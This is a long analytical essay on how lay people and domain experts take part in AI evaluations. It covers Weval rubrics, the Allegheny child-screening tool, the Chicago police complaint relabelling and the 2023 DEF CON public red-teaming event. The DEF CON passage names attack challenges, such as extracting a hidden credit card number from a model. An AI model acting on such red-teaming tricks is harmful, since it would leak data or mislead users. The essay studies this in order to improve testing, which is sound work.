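The Aspen Institute says the project aims for AI that focuses on "what the public actually wants from AI". But Ipsos asked people about the world's problems, not about AI. Someone can rank hunger first and want governments to deal with it through food aid and higher wages, without AI. The same person might want AI to work on a problem they ranked lower, where they think it would do more good.

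Aspen Digital's reason for leaving technology out of the practitioner survey partly answers this. People who don't know what AI can do might limit their answers to what they have seen it do, so it makes sense to ask about needs first. That reason justifies the survey's design but doesn't support the claim about what people want from AI. Aspen Digital could test that claim by going back to the public with a short list of possible uses and asking which ones people would welcome.

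The age of the poll is a smaller problem. Ipsos did the fieldwork in the spring of 2021, about a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT and during a pandemic that might have led people to rank hunger and health higher. However, the World Economic Forum's *Global Survey Shows 74% Are Aware of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2019) reports that hunger, clean water and health already ranked highest in an earlier poll. People can also judge how much hunger matters without having used a chatbot. The answer to the third question will go out of date sooner, because it depends on what AI systems could do when researchers studied them.

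A better objection is that the poll hardly narrowed the choice, because nearly everyone cares about hunger. B Cavello, who directs the work, calls solving world hunger "the most 'Miss America' answer out there" in Aspen Digital's *Reboot* (2026). The public supplied the goal, but practitioners made the contestable decision to put land governance ahead of irrigation or school meals without the public's involvement.

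### Practitioners in place of hungry people

Aspen Digital says the project draws on both practitioners and affected populations, but the survey mostly reached practitioners. Of those who described their employers, 23 worked for NGOs or civil society groups, 18 in academia, ten in the private sector and eight for international organisations. The survey wasn't designed to find people who can't afford food, though some respondents may well have gone hungry or farmed a small plot, and 35 reported expertise in traditional food systems and community initiatives.

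Weighting the answers by region doesn't fix this. It gives an aid worker in West Africa more influence because many people near her are short of food, but her answers are still her opinion rather than theirs. The poll may not reach those people either. MediaNews4U reports the poll's Indian results as the views of "urban Indians", which leaves out the villages where most of the country's farmers live.

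Asking practitioners makes sense because they can compare many villages, and a survey about financing risks would mean little to most people. Collins and Evans would probably also count a farmer who knows how her district settles land disputes as an expert, even without a job title. The working group lists its members by professional post, and none is listed as a farmer, yet the strategy they are working on is to let ordinary people take part in decisions about land. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *No one has to lose* similarly argues that the governance of AI in food systems must be designed "with farmers, not for them".

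### Worries about harm

Before choosing hunger as its focus, Aspen Digital spent six months interviewing a few dozen experts who belong to or work with communities that AI is likely to affect. It asked what those communities might want from an AI system, but many of the experts were preoccupied with harms. Teachers worried about their jobs, artists felt sidelined, and an indigenous activist feared exploitation while also wanting help with language.

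None of these worries could have been selected using the four questions, because the candidates were all development goals. The goal closest to the accounts clerk's worry is "decent work and economic growth", which came fifth in the Ipsos poll. A benchmark for that goal might reward software that makes firms more productive, including the software she fears.

Aspen Digital can reply that one project doesn't have to do everything and that others already test for harm, which is fair as long as someone does that testing. But a tool that helps with land governance can also do damage. A model that finds field boundaries well in satellite images could help a village register its land, or help a company find land that nobody has registered. If the benchmark scores only accuracy, both uses look like progress. The working group could at least count how often a model assigns a field to the wrong family,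 and whether it does so more often when the farmer is a woman.

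## Tests written by communities and domain experts on Weval

Weval is a free platform from the nonprofit that ran the 2023 ranking of AI risks. A doctor or an election monitor can use it to write a test alone, try it on commercial AI models and publish the scores. By contrast, Aspen Digital's working group has to agree on requirements before anyone can build a benchmark for food security.

The argument for such a platform is that a good answer depends on where people use the model. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations*, an imagined doctor in Mumbai asks a chatbot about a well-nourished woman with joint pain, fatigue and slight hair loss. The chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections from poor sanitation, and overlooks the autoimmune conditions that are more typical in women of her age. The doctor notices the mistake but has no way to add it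 to AI companies' tests. The project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* adds that companies and universities can't write a test for every setting, so the people who work in those settings need tools to write their own.

### From a question to a score

A contributor to Weval writes a set of prompts and a rubric, which lists the criteria a good answer should meet. Weval sends the prompts to several AI models. A grader, usually another AI model, then judges how fully each answer meets each criterion, and Weval averages the scores.

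An example in Weval's guide for contributors checks whether a model asks questions before it gives tax advice. The user asks for help with taxes, then mentions changing jobs and moving to another state in the middle of the year, and finally asks what else to consider. The model replies each time, and Weval marks the three replies together. The rubric has three criteria:

- The model asks at least one clarifying question before giving suggestions.
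- The replies contain between 30 and 500 words.
- The replies don't contain the phrase "not a tax advisor" or "not a financial advisor".

Ordinary software can check the last two. The first needs judgement, so Weval gives it to the graders. By default, these are two openly available models, one from Alibaba and one from OpenAI. The graders give a mark of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Suppose a model asks one vague question, gets 0.5 for it and meets the other two criteria. Its score is (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.83. If the contributor weights asking questions three times as heavily as each of the other criteria, the same replies score (3 × 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 0.70.

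The last criterion also reflects its author's opinion that a disclaimer makes the answer worse. A lawyer might think that leaving one out is irresponsible, but the lawyer can see the criterion and object to it, because Weval's criteria are mostly in plain language. Anyone may also copy a public test and change it.

A contributor can keep a test private or propose it for the public library. Weval reruns the public tests automatically, so a contributor can see whether an update has made a model worse at something they care about. The organisers still decide which subjects the library covers, and they limit it to civic ones, such as mental health crises, misinformation, democratic processes and discrimination.

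The guide also shows how easily a contributor can write a bad rubric. Contributors may list alternative ways to pass, such as answering directly or asking for more information first. Weval counts only the best-scoring alternative, which makes up half of the total score. According to the guide, contributors commonly create alternatives by accident, because one extra dash in the file is enough. In one of its examples, a model averages 80% on the required criteria but scores zero on the alternatives, so its total is 40%, and someone who saw only that total would blame the model rather than the rubric.

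Weval contributors can submit tests without naming an author or citing sources, while ImpactBench contributors are asked for evidence behind each new measure. Weval's looser rule makes it easier for a midwife without a research paper to contribute, but it also makes it easier for people to submit tests based on mistaken beliefs.

### Three tests with partners

*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, briefly describes three tests that the nonprofit or other organisations ran on Weval. It gives no scores for them.

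For Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, the nonprofit worked with Factum, a Sri Lankan think tank, and grassroots civil society groups to test models on practical civic questions. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt included local context. Generic advice such as "contact your local election office" would be little help to a voter in Colombo who asks which documents to take to the polling station. The review credits the partners jointly for the evaluation, but doesn't say who wrote the criteria or whether anyone checked the graders' marks.

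A study by Democracy Reporting International, which Factum's website lists as Factum's *Biased by Design*, describes its method in more detail, although it may not be the same test. Sri Lanka hadn't held local elections for nearly seven years, and new voters were increasingly getting information from chatbots. The researchers put 18 questions about the electoral process and the main campaign issues to four chatbots in English, Tamil and Sinhala, which makes 216 answers if they asked each question once. They reported problems including incomplete and inaccurate information. An English-only benchmark could have missed any errors that appeared only in Tamil or Sinhala.

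The second test covers suicidality, child safety and psychotic symptoms. The Collective Intelligence Project chose the subject because reports of mental health crises involving chatbots were increasing. It developed the test with mental health professionals and the Human Line Project, a group that supports people harmed in conversations with chatbots. Of the three partnerships, this one has the clearest link to lived experience, but the review doesn't report what the group contributed, who checked the criteria or how the models performed.

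In India, the nonprofit research group SimPPL used Weval to test models on reproductive and maternal health in three Indian languages. Twenty medical professionals checked the questions. The test covered accuracy, language quality and safety. The review says the test highlighted risks but doesn't list them. This is the only one of the three tests for which the review says who checked the material, though it doesn't mention any check of the rubric or the marks.

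Professionals and organised groups did most of the identifiable work. Weval welcomes contributions from everyone, but describes itself as being for developers, AI researchers and domain experts. Relying on experts suits many medical questions, because a patient may not recognise a wrong diagnosis. But a pregnant woman may know that the recommended clinic is four hours away by bus, or that her mother-in-law reads the messages on her phone. A doctor who reviews questions or a health worker who visits the village might think of these problems without having to live with them.

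### Global Dialogues and the choice of tests

The Collective Intelligence Project also uses Global Dialogues to hear from people who will never write a rubric. In 2025 it held six, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. It recruits people from different groups, uses AI to translate and guide the discussion, and looks for both minority concerns and views that have support across the groups.

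Some of the answers would be useful to an evaluator. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, 47% of participants said talking to chatbots made them feel more certain of their beliefs, which is a good reason to test whether models agree with users too readily. The project also reports that 13.7% said someone they knew had had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting experience with AI.

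The nonprofit says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry, and the UK and US AI safety institutes used the findings to question their assumptions and "shape evaluation agendas". But it doesn't name a test that any of them added, dropped or changed as a result. It also doesn't link its own mental health test to the 13.7% figure.

One test, the Digital Twin Evaluation Framework, couldn't exist without the dialogues. It runs on Weval and measures how accurately models represent the views of different demographic groups, using participants' answers as the standard. An evaluator could, for example, ask a model how older women in Kenya would answer a question about AI in schools, and compare its reply with what older Kenyan women said in the dialogue. The organisers chose this test, which participants hadn't asked for, because they expect AI agents to start acting on people's behalf.

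So Global Dialogues has supplied the data for a test, but there is no public evidence that its participants' priorities have determined one.

A separate exercise in the United States gave the public more influence over the contents of a test for political bias. The organisers argued that no group of experts could write a definition of bias that all sides would accept. They brought together about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives, who identified shared principles about truth-seeking and neutrality. The process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with more than 70% consensus across the political groups about what counts as bias.

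The organisers picked the topic, and the review doesn't give the number of criteria that participants wrote in their own words. But political bias is a good subject for this approach. Although a dietitian can tell a patient that a diet is dangerous, a political scientist can't settle whether an answer treats conservatives fairly by telling a conservative that it does.

### What experts, lay users and models put in a rubric

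If professionals write most of the rubrics, it would help to know what lay people would have written. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that compared professionals and lay people with each other and with AI models.

The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers, five people who had received professional advice on nutrition, and five who had got help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each person worked on three tasks in their subject. The nutrition tasks were about breakfast cereal, diet with Crohn's disease (a chronic bowel condition) and weight loss. In the maths tasks, an AI tutor had to give a hint, respond to a student's mistake and explain a concept. Participants read the prompt and wrote criteria for a good answer. Then they read answers from three models and revised their criteria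 or added new ones. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same exercise.

The dietitians used knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. For the cereal task, one wanted the recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A lay user asked for every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model generated a criterion requiring a "detailed assessment" of the added sugar. A grader could check the dietitian's criterion against the packet, but would have to guess what counts as a detailed assessment.

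Szymanski and colleagues sorted the criteria by theme and counted them. The table gives the average number per participant or model, before and after they read the answers.

| Theme | Experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of diets | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions (nutrition) | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Layout (nutrition) | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |
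| Easy to understand (nutrition) | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Layout (maths) | 0, then 1.8 | 1.0, then 1.6 | 0, then 0.8 |
| Correct maths concepts | 0.8, then 0.8 | 0, then 0 | 4.2, then 2.2 |

The lay users wrote no criteria about the safety of diets. A clear, well-organised answer that recommends a harmful diet might therefore get full marks on a rubric written only by them. The experts wrote nothing about layout until they saw the answers.

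Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users emphasized layout and understandability more than experts did. Their counts support this for layout. But after reading some answers, the dietitians wrote more than twice as many criteria about understandability as the lay users did. This may be because explaining things to patients is part of a dietitian's job.

The models' criteria mostly restated the task, although more of them covered correct maths than the teachers' did. The models were worse at identifying what was missing or wrong. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added a criterion to exclude them, but the models didn't flag them. The models' criteria sometimes contradicted the experts'. A teacher wanted the tutor to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, but one model included a criterion for breaking down the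 steps that followed. Two of the lay users broadly agreed with the teacher. One wanted the tutor to guide students to the answer before showing them the error, and the other wanted it to let them finish the problem.

After reading the answers, all three groups started writing criteria for things the answers already did well, such as using bullet points. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output, and review the outputs later if the budget allows. Lay users would add criteria while trying out the product, and models would write the routine checks.

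That plan is sensible, but nobody in the experiment tried it, and the researchers didn't test whether any group's rubric produced more reliable scores. With five people in each group, one talkative participant could change an average a lot. Nine of the ten lay users had a university degree, and all ten had already received professional help, so people who can't afford a dietitian had no say. The models were from 2024 and got minimal instructions, so newer models with better instructions might well write more specific criteria.

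In later research, *Learning to judge* (2026) found that models can write sensible criteria and apply them, but that their scores become less reliable when the answer depends on facts. RAND, a US research organisation, found that giving a grader model a rubric reduced its errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. Its best grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Neither result shows whether patients and dietitians would write different rubrics, so the evidence on that still comes mainly from 20 people.

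### When models do the marking

These results matter for Weval because its graders are models. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that such graders are "individually fragile and prone to biased outputs". It recommends checking their marks against evidence, using several different models, and testing whether small changes to the instructions alter the result. Weval uses two graders by default and lets contributors choose others. Using two helps when only one makes a mistake, but not when both make the same error about pregnancy or neither works well in a particular Indian language.

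The nonprofit's other response is to have people write questions and evaluate models' answers. It does this through Samiksha, a programme it launched in India in 2025 with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people for small data tasks. Samiksha has collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 manual evaluations, covering health, farming, education and law. Paying workers lets people who can't afford to volunteer take part. But human marking at this scale takes money and staff, which the lone doctor on Weval doesn't have.

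A grader can also follow a rubric perfectly and reward the wrong answer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When Safety Evals Select Against the Best Responses* describes a model that answers every expression of distress with sympathy and a helpline number. That model scores reasonably well on safety because it says nothing dangerous. Good therapy involves asking what happened and gently challenging distorted beliefs, but a model that does this has more chances to say something wrong.

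Contributors can reduce this problem by adding criteria for good support, such as acknowledging the person's difficulty, and giving those criteria enough weight. A good rubric for mental health would probably need input from both clinicians, who know when it is appropriate to challenge someone, and people who have been through a crisis, who know whether being given a helpline number was a relief or felt like a way to end the conversation.

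### Who decides to write a test

Weval's public library contains whatever contributors thought worth testing, within the civic subjects that the organisers allow. Weval has no equivalent of AISI's list of priorities or the 2023 vote. If 40 lawyers and two midwives contribute, the library will cover contracts much better than childbirth, whichever the public thinks is more important. To contribute, a person has to hear about Weval, have free time and believe that their knowledge is worth writing down.

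The Collective Intelligence Project replies that scale will solve much of this problem, because an AI company can dismiss one test as an edge case but not hundreds from around the world that show the same weakness. That is a good answer to the worry that a single contributor is eccentric, but it doesn't help people whose problem never gets into the library. The composite leaderboards combine many of the library's tests, so they have the same gaps.

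The organisers also recruit partners, which is a better remedy. The partnerships in Sri Lanka and India covered subjects that American companies were unlikely to test on their own. But an organisation that recruits partners also chooses whose problems get attention, and it can find local professionals much more easily than their patients.

The nonprofit says tests on Weval influenced how companies tuned models and planned releases in 2025, though it doesn't name a model that changed in its review. For 2026, it announced a test of farming advice in India, with Anthropic and Karya, that is supposed to start from how farmers use AI, including by voice. It didn't say in the announcement whether farmers will help write the rubric.

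## Lay people as testers and interpreters of results

Besides writing rubrics for an evaluation, lay people can label data, try to break a system, and help interpret results. The usual reason for involving them is moral: people should have a say in systems that affect them. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, Matias and Price (2025) add a scientific reason, arguing that an evaluation can be more accurate when people with lived experience help design it, collect the data, and interpret the findings.

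Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that uses statistics to investigate human rights violations. Their paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences reviews earlier research and describes projects they worked on. It argues from examples and doesn't report a new experiment.

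### Five ways to improve an evaluation

Matias and Price name five parts of an evaluation that the public can improve: equipoise, explanation, measurement, inference and interpretation.

Equipoise matters before anyone collects data. In medicine, the word usually means that doctors don't know which of two treatments is better. Matias and Price use it for when people who disagree, or are unsure what to do, commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. The examples in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* include truth commissions and decisions about who receives donated organs. A county and the parents it investigates could agree in advance on what result would show that a piece of software treats families unfairly. Without that agreement, either side could reject the test because it disliked the result.

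Engineers may not be able to fully explain why a system behaves as it does from its code, because its behavior depends partly on what users do. In one of Matias's field experiments on Reddit, participants helped test hypotheses about the site. The work produced a theory of how people's fact-checking affects what a recommendation algorithm promotes.

HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that is supposed to improve patients' health. Healthcare costs are easy to track, so researchers may use them as a stand-in for health. But costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor or when nobody orders a screening test. Patients and nurses are well placed to notice when this happens.

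Inference means drawing a conclusion from the numbers. A researcher who sees users' behaviour change during an experiment on a website may attribute the change to the experiment when it was caused by the company altering the site that week. Users who talk to the researcher afterwards can point out that the site was altered.

The last step is interpretation, where Matias and Price hope that the public can be "creative partners in the scientific and policy interpretation of evaluation findings". Suppose a county starts using software to screen parents, and parents then make fewer complaints. Officials might conclude that parents trust the new system, but the parents might explain that they are afraid a complaint will count against them.

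### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Matias and Price's example for inference comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county to report that a child is being neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped screeners decide. It uses county records to estimate the probability that the county will remove the child from home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. State law requires an investigation of all reports of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool doesn't affect those.

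The county had good reason to want help because, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff had been dismissing 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

The developers judged the model mainly by a standard measure, AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child whom the county later removed from home has a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom it didn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The tool's AUC was 0.739, so it ranked about three in four such pairs correctly. The developers also calculated AUC separately by race to support their claim that the tool was fair.

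HRDAG (2023) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and the US Department of Justice became concerned that the county's tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities as risky. The ACLU asked the county for data and analysed them with HRDAG. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* mostly uses the developers' measures but applies them to different things.

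Their starting point was that the county had tested the tool on individual children but used it on households. For example, a caller might be worried about the five-year-old in a family whose children, aged 5, 10 and 15, have scores of 5, 10 and 18. The screener doesn't see the five-year-old's low score, because the 15-year-old's 18 puts the whole household in the "high-risk" group. The county then investigates unless a supervisor overrides the rule.

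The analysts found that Black and non-Black families received most individual scores from 1 to 20 at similar rates. But the household rule classed 33% of Black households as "high risk", compared with 20% of non-Black households. Differences in the number of children didn't explain the gap. Testing the tool the way the county used it also sometimes gave a lower AUC and more false alarms.

The analysts then compared children across racial groups. Calculating the AUC separately for each race can miss a serious problem, as these invented scores for eight children show.

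| | Later removed from home | Stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| Black children | 18, 19 | 14, 15 |
| Non-Black children | 12, 13 | 8, 9 |

Within each row, every removed child scores higher than every child who stayed at home, so the AUC is a perfect 1 for both groups. But the Black children who stayed at home score higher than the non-Black children whom the county removed, so a screener who investigates the highest scores first would visit the wrong families. Cross-AUC (xAUC) detects this by comparing removed children in one group with children who stayed at home in the other. For removed non-Black children and Black children who stayed, the xAUC here is 0. The real results were much less extreme, but the ACLU's analysis found significantly worse cross-group performance for Black people under every method it tried for combining the scores.

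The analysts also found that the county could have left juvenile probation data out of the tool with little effect on its AUC, the developers' own measure. A household's score could rise because someone in it had ever been on juvenile probation. This applied to 27% of reports about Black households and 9% of those about other households. When the analysts retrained the model without any juvenile probation data, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, and the share of affected families that it labelled high risk fell by more than 10%.

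This case is a better example of improved evaluation than of public involvement. The ACLU's methods section describes records, model weights and official documents, but doesn't mention parents choosing the measures or interpreting the results. Advocates for affected families raised the concern, and statisticians worked out how to test it. HRDAG nonetheless presents the project as showing the value of involving the public. The county says on its website that community engagement was part of the process around the tool, so involving the public doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the right test.

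*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the racial gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The results for removals were similar when the study used reports that the county must investigate by law as a comparison group.

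ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* notes that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan created the tool. They therefore have a stake in the answer, but that isn't a reason to dismiss their results, and HRDAG and the ACLU weren't neutral either.

Both analyses could be right, because the ACLU examined how the tool scores families, while Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether screeners treat families more equally with the tool than without it. A flawed tool can improve on flawed human judgement, so a county deciding whether to switch the tool off needs to compare the two. But a mother whose score is higher because she was once in jail may care more about whether she can ever clear her name, and a smaller average gap doesn't help her with that.

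Both analyses are limited to some extent because the tool predicts removal from home, which is a county decision and not the same as harm to a child. The tool also influences which families the county investigates, and so which children the county removes. Parents and caseworkers might have useful views on what to measure instead, such as whether the child was safe a year later.

### Relabelling Chicago police complaints

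In Chicago, members of the public did much more of the work. The police department had to report on complaints about its officers, but for a long time it published only its own summaries. In 2020, a court ordered it to release the complaints after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a local journalism and human rights organisation.

The official records listed each complaint under only one category. HRDAG gives the example of someone who says that an officer committed sexual misconduct during an "improper search of person". The department would file the whole complaint under "improper search of person", so anyone who counted the sexual misconduct complaints in the official data would miss it, even if they counted correctly.

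The Invisible Institute recruited volunteers to read the complaints. Its data director, Trina Reynolds-Tyler, had worked as a human rights organiser on the city's South and West Sides, and she led more than 400 volunteers, according to the institute's *Beneath the Surface*. HRDAG trained the volunteers, who included community organisers, human rights experts and other residents. They labelled complaints with categories such as "sexual violation", "home invasion", "neglect" and "policing parents and children".

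There were too many documents to read by hand, so Reynolds-Tyler and an HRDAG data scientist, Tarak Shah, trained a machine-learning model on the volunteers' labels and used it to sort the rest. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025) reports that the police summaries often made complaints sound less serious than they were. Some complaints that volunteers labelled as sexual assault or rape appeared in the summaries as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search.

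The volunteers also noticed repeated complaints that the police had done little after people reported someone missing. Reynolds-Tyler and a colleague, Sarah Conway, investigated, and their work won a Pulitzer Prize. In *Help Us Report on Sexual Assault and Misconduct*, Khwaja credits the relabelling with first showing that the department had mislabelled sexual misconduct claims. This led to another investigation, in which the Invisible Institute and ProPublica reviewed more than 300 such complaints spanning a decade.

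This is good evidence that lay people can improve measurement. The volunteers replaced a category that suited the police with categories closer to what people had complained about, and reporters could check the result against individual cases. The evidence that the volunteers needed lived experience to do this is weaker, since a careful reader from another city might also recognise an allegation of rape in a file marked "search". Lived experience is more likely to have helped with the missing-persons pattern, because residents who knew families with a missing relative might have paid attention to complaints that others would skim.

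The case also isn't quite an evaluation of AI, because the volunteers were correcting human record-keeping with the help of an AI model. But the same mistake can easily happen in AI evaluation. If a company gives each bad chatbot conversation only one label, and files a conversation about suicide under "medical advice", it will undercount the more serious problem.

### Can two cases carry the claim?

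Matias and Price consider the objections that involving the public makes results subjective, produces unreliable data, yields findings too narrow to generalise, and costs too much. They reply mostly by pointing to their own cases and to the long record of participatory science, in which the public helps with research.

Like lay people, experts make subjective choices, and they sometimes admit it. The Allegheny tool's developers called one of their thresholds for choosing variables "rather arbitrary" and said they had found it by trial and error. That threshold could have decided whether a parent's psychiatric diagnosis raised the family's score. Involving the public adds more opinions, but it can also make people defend choices that would otherwise get little scrutiny.

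Matias and Price argue that volunteers can produce robust data when the work means something to them. That is plausible for Chicago, where the volunteers had chosen to spend their time on complaints about their own police. But people who volunteer to read such complaints may also be quicker than others to believe them. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same 200 complaints to several readers, including some from outside the project, and seeing how often they agree. HRDAG's newsletter about the project doesn't report an agreement rate.

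The charge of narrowness is partly true, since what volunteers learned about Chicago's records may not apply to Houston's. However, Matias and Price stress that AI systems adapt to their social setting, which affects the results. If so, a test that ignores the setting doesn't produce general knowledge either. Allegheny's tool had a respectable AUC, but the test didn't measure what happened once the county combined siblings' scores. A narrow answer is often the right one for a tool that one county uses, but when a chatbot has users in every country, someone still has to work out which local findings apply elsewhere.

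The hardest objection to answer is that public involvement takes a long time. View From the Ground's *Vol. 3 Issue 11* (2021) reports that by November 2021, the Chicago project had spent six months on data analysis with HRDAG and more than 200 volunteers. The ACLU received its Allegheny data in July 2021 and sent the county a paper for comment in January 2023. SecureBio had four days to test Astra. Public involvement on Chicago's scale can work for a system that a government will use for years, but it can't happen between the end of a model's training and its release. Evaluators could still do the slow part before the next model exists, for example by having patients help define a harmful answer.

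Even if all four replies succeed, they show only that public involvement needn't harm an evaluation. Two successes can't establish whether it usually improves one. Price's organisation took part in both projects, and she writes that she and Matias began the paper hoping to show that well-designed participation can greatly strengthen AI science. That isn't dishonest, but authors who set out to illustrate a benefit will naturally choose cases that have it, and are much less likely to write up a project in which volunteers spent six months in discussion and found nothing.

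There was also no comparison group, because nobody gave the Chicago complaints to trained analysts without ties to the city to see what they would miss. Research in other fields doesn't provide this evidence either. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a systematic review of projects in cancer care, found that few studies checked whether participation affected fairness, accountability or trust. Most measured whether people considered the product usable and acceptable.

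The cases support a modest version of the claim, that outsiders with a different interest in the answer sometimes find what official categories and standard measures hide. In Chicago those outsiders included many residents, while in Allegheny they were mainly lawyers and statisticians.

### Public red teaming at DEF CON

The best-known attempt to use the public as testers took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large computer security conference in Las Vegas. The White House had announced that leading AI developers would let people attack their models there. Over a weekend, about 2,200 people tried to break eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations.

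The organisers, who came from the security community and AI nonprofits, wrote 21 challenges on false information, bias, privacy, security and other subjects. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to pick a challenge, try to make a model fail, and submit the conversation for points. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number. In a well-known exchange, a student got a model to insist that nine plus ten is 21.

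The models are long out of date, so their specific failures matter little now, but the format is still worth studying. Participants had a lot of freedom in how they attacked the models and very little in deciding what counted as a failure. They could try any trick to make a model state a falsehood about an election. But no challenge covered the worry that an employer would replace a worker with the model, and no conversation could have demonstrated that harm. Harms outside the 21 challenges earned no points, so participants who wanted to win had a reason to ignore them.

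Some concerns were about possible harms from the exercise itself rather than the model's output. One community college student who joined a competition of this kind worried that companies were using such events to collect valuable data while appearing to listen to communities.

Fixed challenges make results comparable, so a company can see which of eight models leaks private data most easily. They also give beginners a place to start. Testers working on a challenge can still run into the unexpected failures that Schwartz and colleagues hope the public will find. But the DEF CON format was much better suited to finding new ways to cause known harms than to finding new harms.

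*AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) argues that participatory AI typically starts after someone has defined the problem and the criteria for success, which leaves minority communities little room to change what a system is for. The paper proposes starting with people's experiences.

A February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, went some way in that direction. Its organisers took inspiration from DEF CON but put more emphasis on working together. Participants attacked models and also explored how people might use them in important areas of Black life, which let them discuss consequences as well as outputs. One participant, however, thought that beginners were getting too much too soon.

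The closest alternatives from 2025 are audits and longer studies rather than big public events. Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, presented at a side event of the AI Action Summit, describes a method for auditing with affected communities at the centre. mySociety's examples include algorithms in criminal justice, discrimination by ride-hailing platforms, and social services in cities. These audits start with a system that already affects people and test its outcomes. A driver who thinks an app gives him worse fares can take that suspicion to the auditors without first finding a matching challenge on a board.

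*WeAudit* (2025) gave lay users of generative AI three weeks to test it, instead of 50 minutes. Its tools help people notice possible harms, reflect on them and describe them in a form developers can use. The researchers also interviewed people who build generative AI, because a lay tester can find a real problem but describe it too vaguely for anyone to fix.

The Chicago volunteers had labels to apply, but they also met in groups and talked to the people running the project, who were willing to follow up a pattern outside the original task. DEF CON's participants mostly lacked these opportunities. Organisers of red-teaming events could provide them with little effort by adding an open category, giving people time to discuss it, and publishing what they raised even when no test could measure it.

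### How well do non-experts audit public services?

Lay people might do more than red teaming and labelling. For example, a city that plans to use an algorithm to allocate housing could first ask residents to review the plan. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction) tested how well non-experts do this.

The researchers recruited 110 people through Prolific. To take part, people had to watch a short video about AI bias and answer two questions about it correctly. They then saw a worked example in which a fictional social worker reviews an algorithm for choosing job applicants. Each participant reviewed up to three of 13 systems based on real government uses of AI. One, like Allegheny's tool, predicted which families were at risk of outcomes such as child neglect. For each system, participants said what it might overlook,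 how risky a mistake would be, which groups it might harm, and which group its designers should focus on most.

On a five-point scale, they rated the risk of a mistake at 4.33 for a system that detects immigration fraud but 3.20 for one that optimises renewable energy. Age, gender, income and education made no significant difference to the ratings.

Participants' ratings also rose with the severity of the possible harm. The researchers scored each system's severity themselves on a five-point scale, and the paper calls these scores "expert-coded". The relationship was statistically significant but weak. Each extra point of severity went with an increase of 0.14 in participants' ratings, so moving from the bottom of the severity scale to the top would add only about half a point.

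In the paper, 81.5% of participants identified at least one group that the researchers considered at risk. That is easy to do when choosing from a list. If the list had 12 groups and the researchers expected four of them, someone who ticked three at random would include at least one of the four about 75% of the time. Participants found an average of 51.6% of the expected groups for each system, which is a more informative result. They usually spotted risks related to race and national origin but often missed age, gender and parental status. For parental status, they found only 29% of the cases that the researchers expected, which would be a serious gap in a review of a child welfare tool.

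Participants did much worse on some systems than others. Everyone named at least one group the researchers expected for the housing and Covid vaccine distribution systems, compared with 29.6% for a system that evaluates educational content. The harms of that system may have been harder to see, or the researchers' list may have been more debatable.

The study couldn't show the difference, because it treated the researchers' list as the right answer. Participants also named groups that the researchers hadn't expected for any of the 13 systems, such as veterans. The paper calls these false positives, but allows that they may reflect a wider social sensitivity. If a veteran pointed out that a housing algorithm misreads military pensions, the study would count it as a mistake, even though this is the kind of contribution the public is supposed to make. Naming a harm outside the list lowered the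 score in this study, whereas at DEF CON it earned no points.

Jackson and colleagues also report a gap between noticing a harm and wanting to fix it. Participants named veterans as at risk more often than they chose them as a priority for designers, while they chose people with low incomes as a priority more often than they named them as at risk. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them. Even if they are real, someone can reasonably think both that an algorithm might harm veterans and that poverty matters more.

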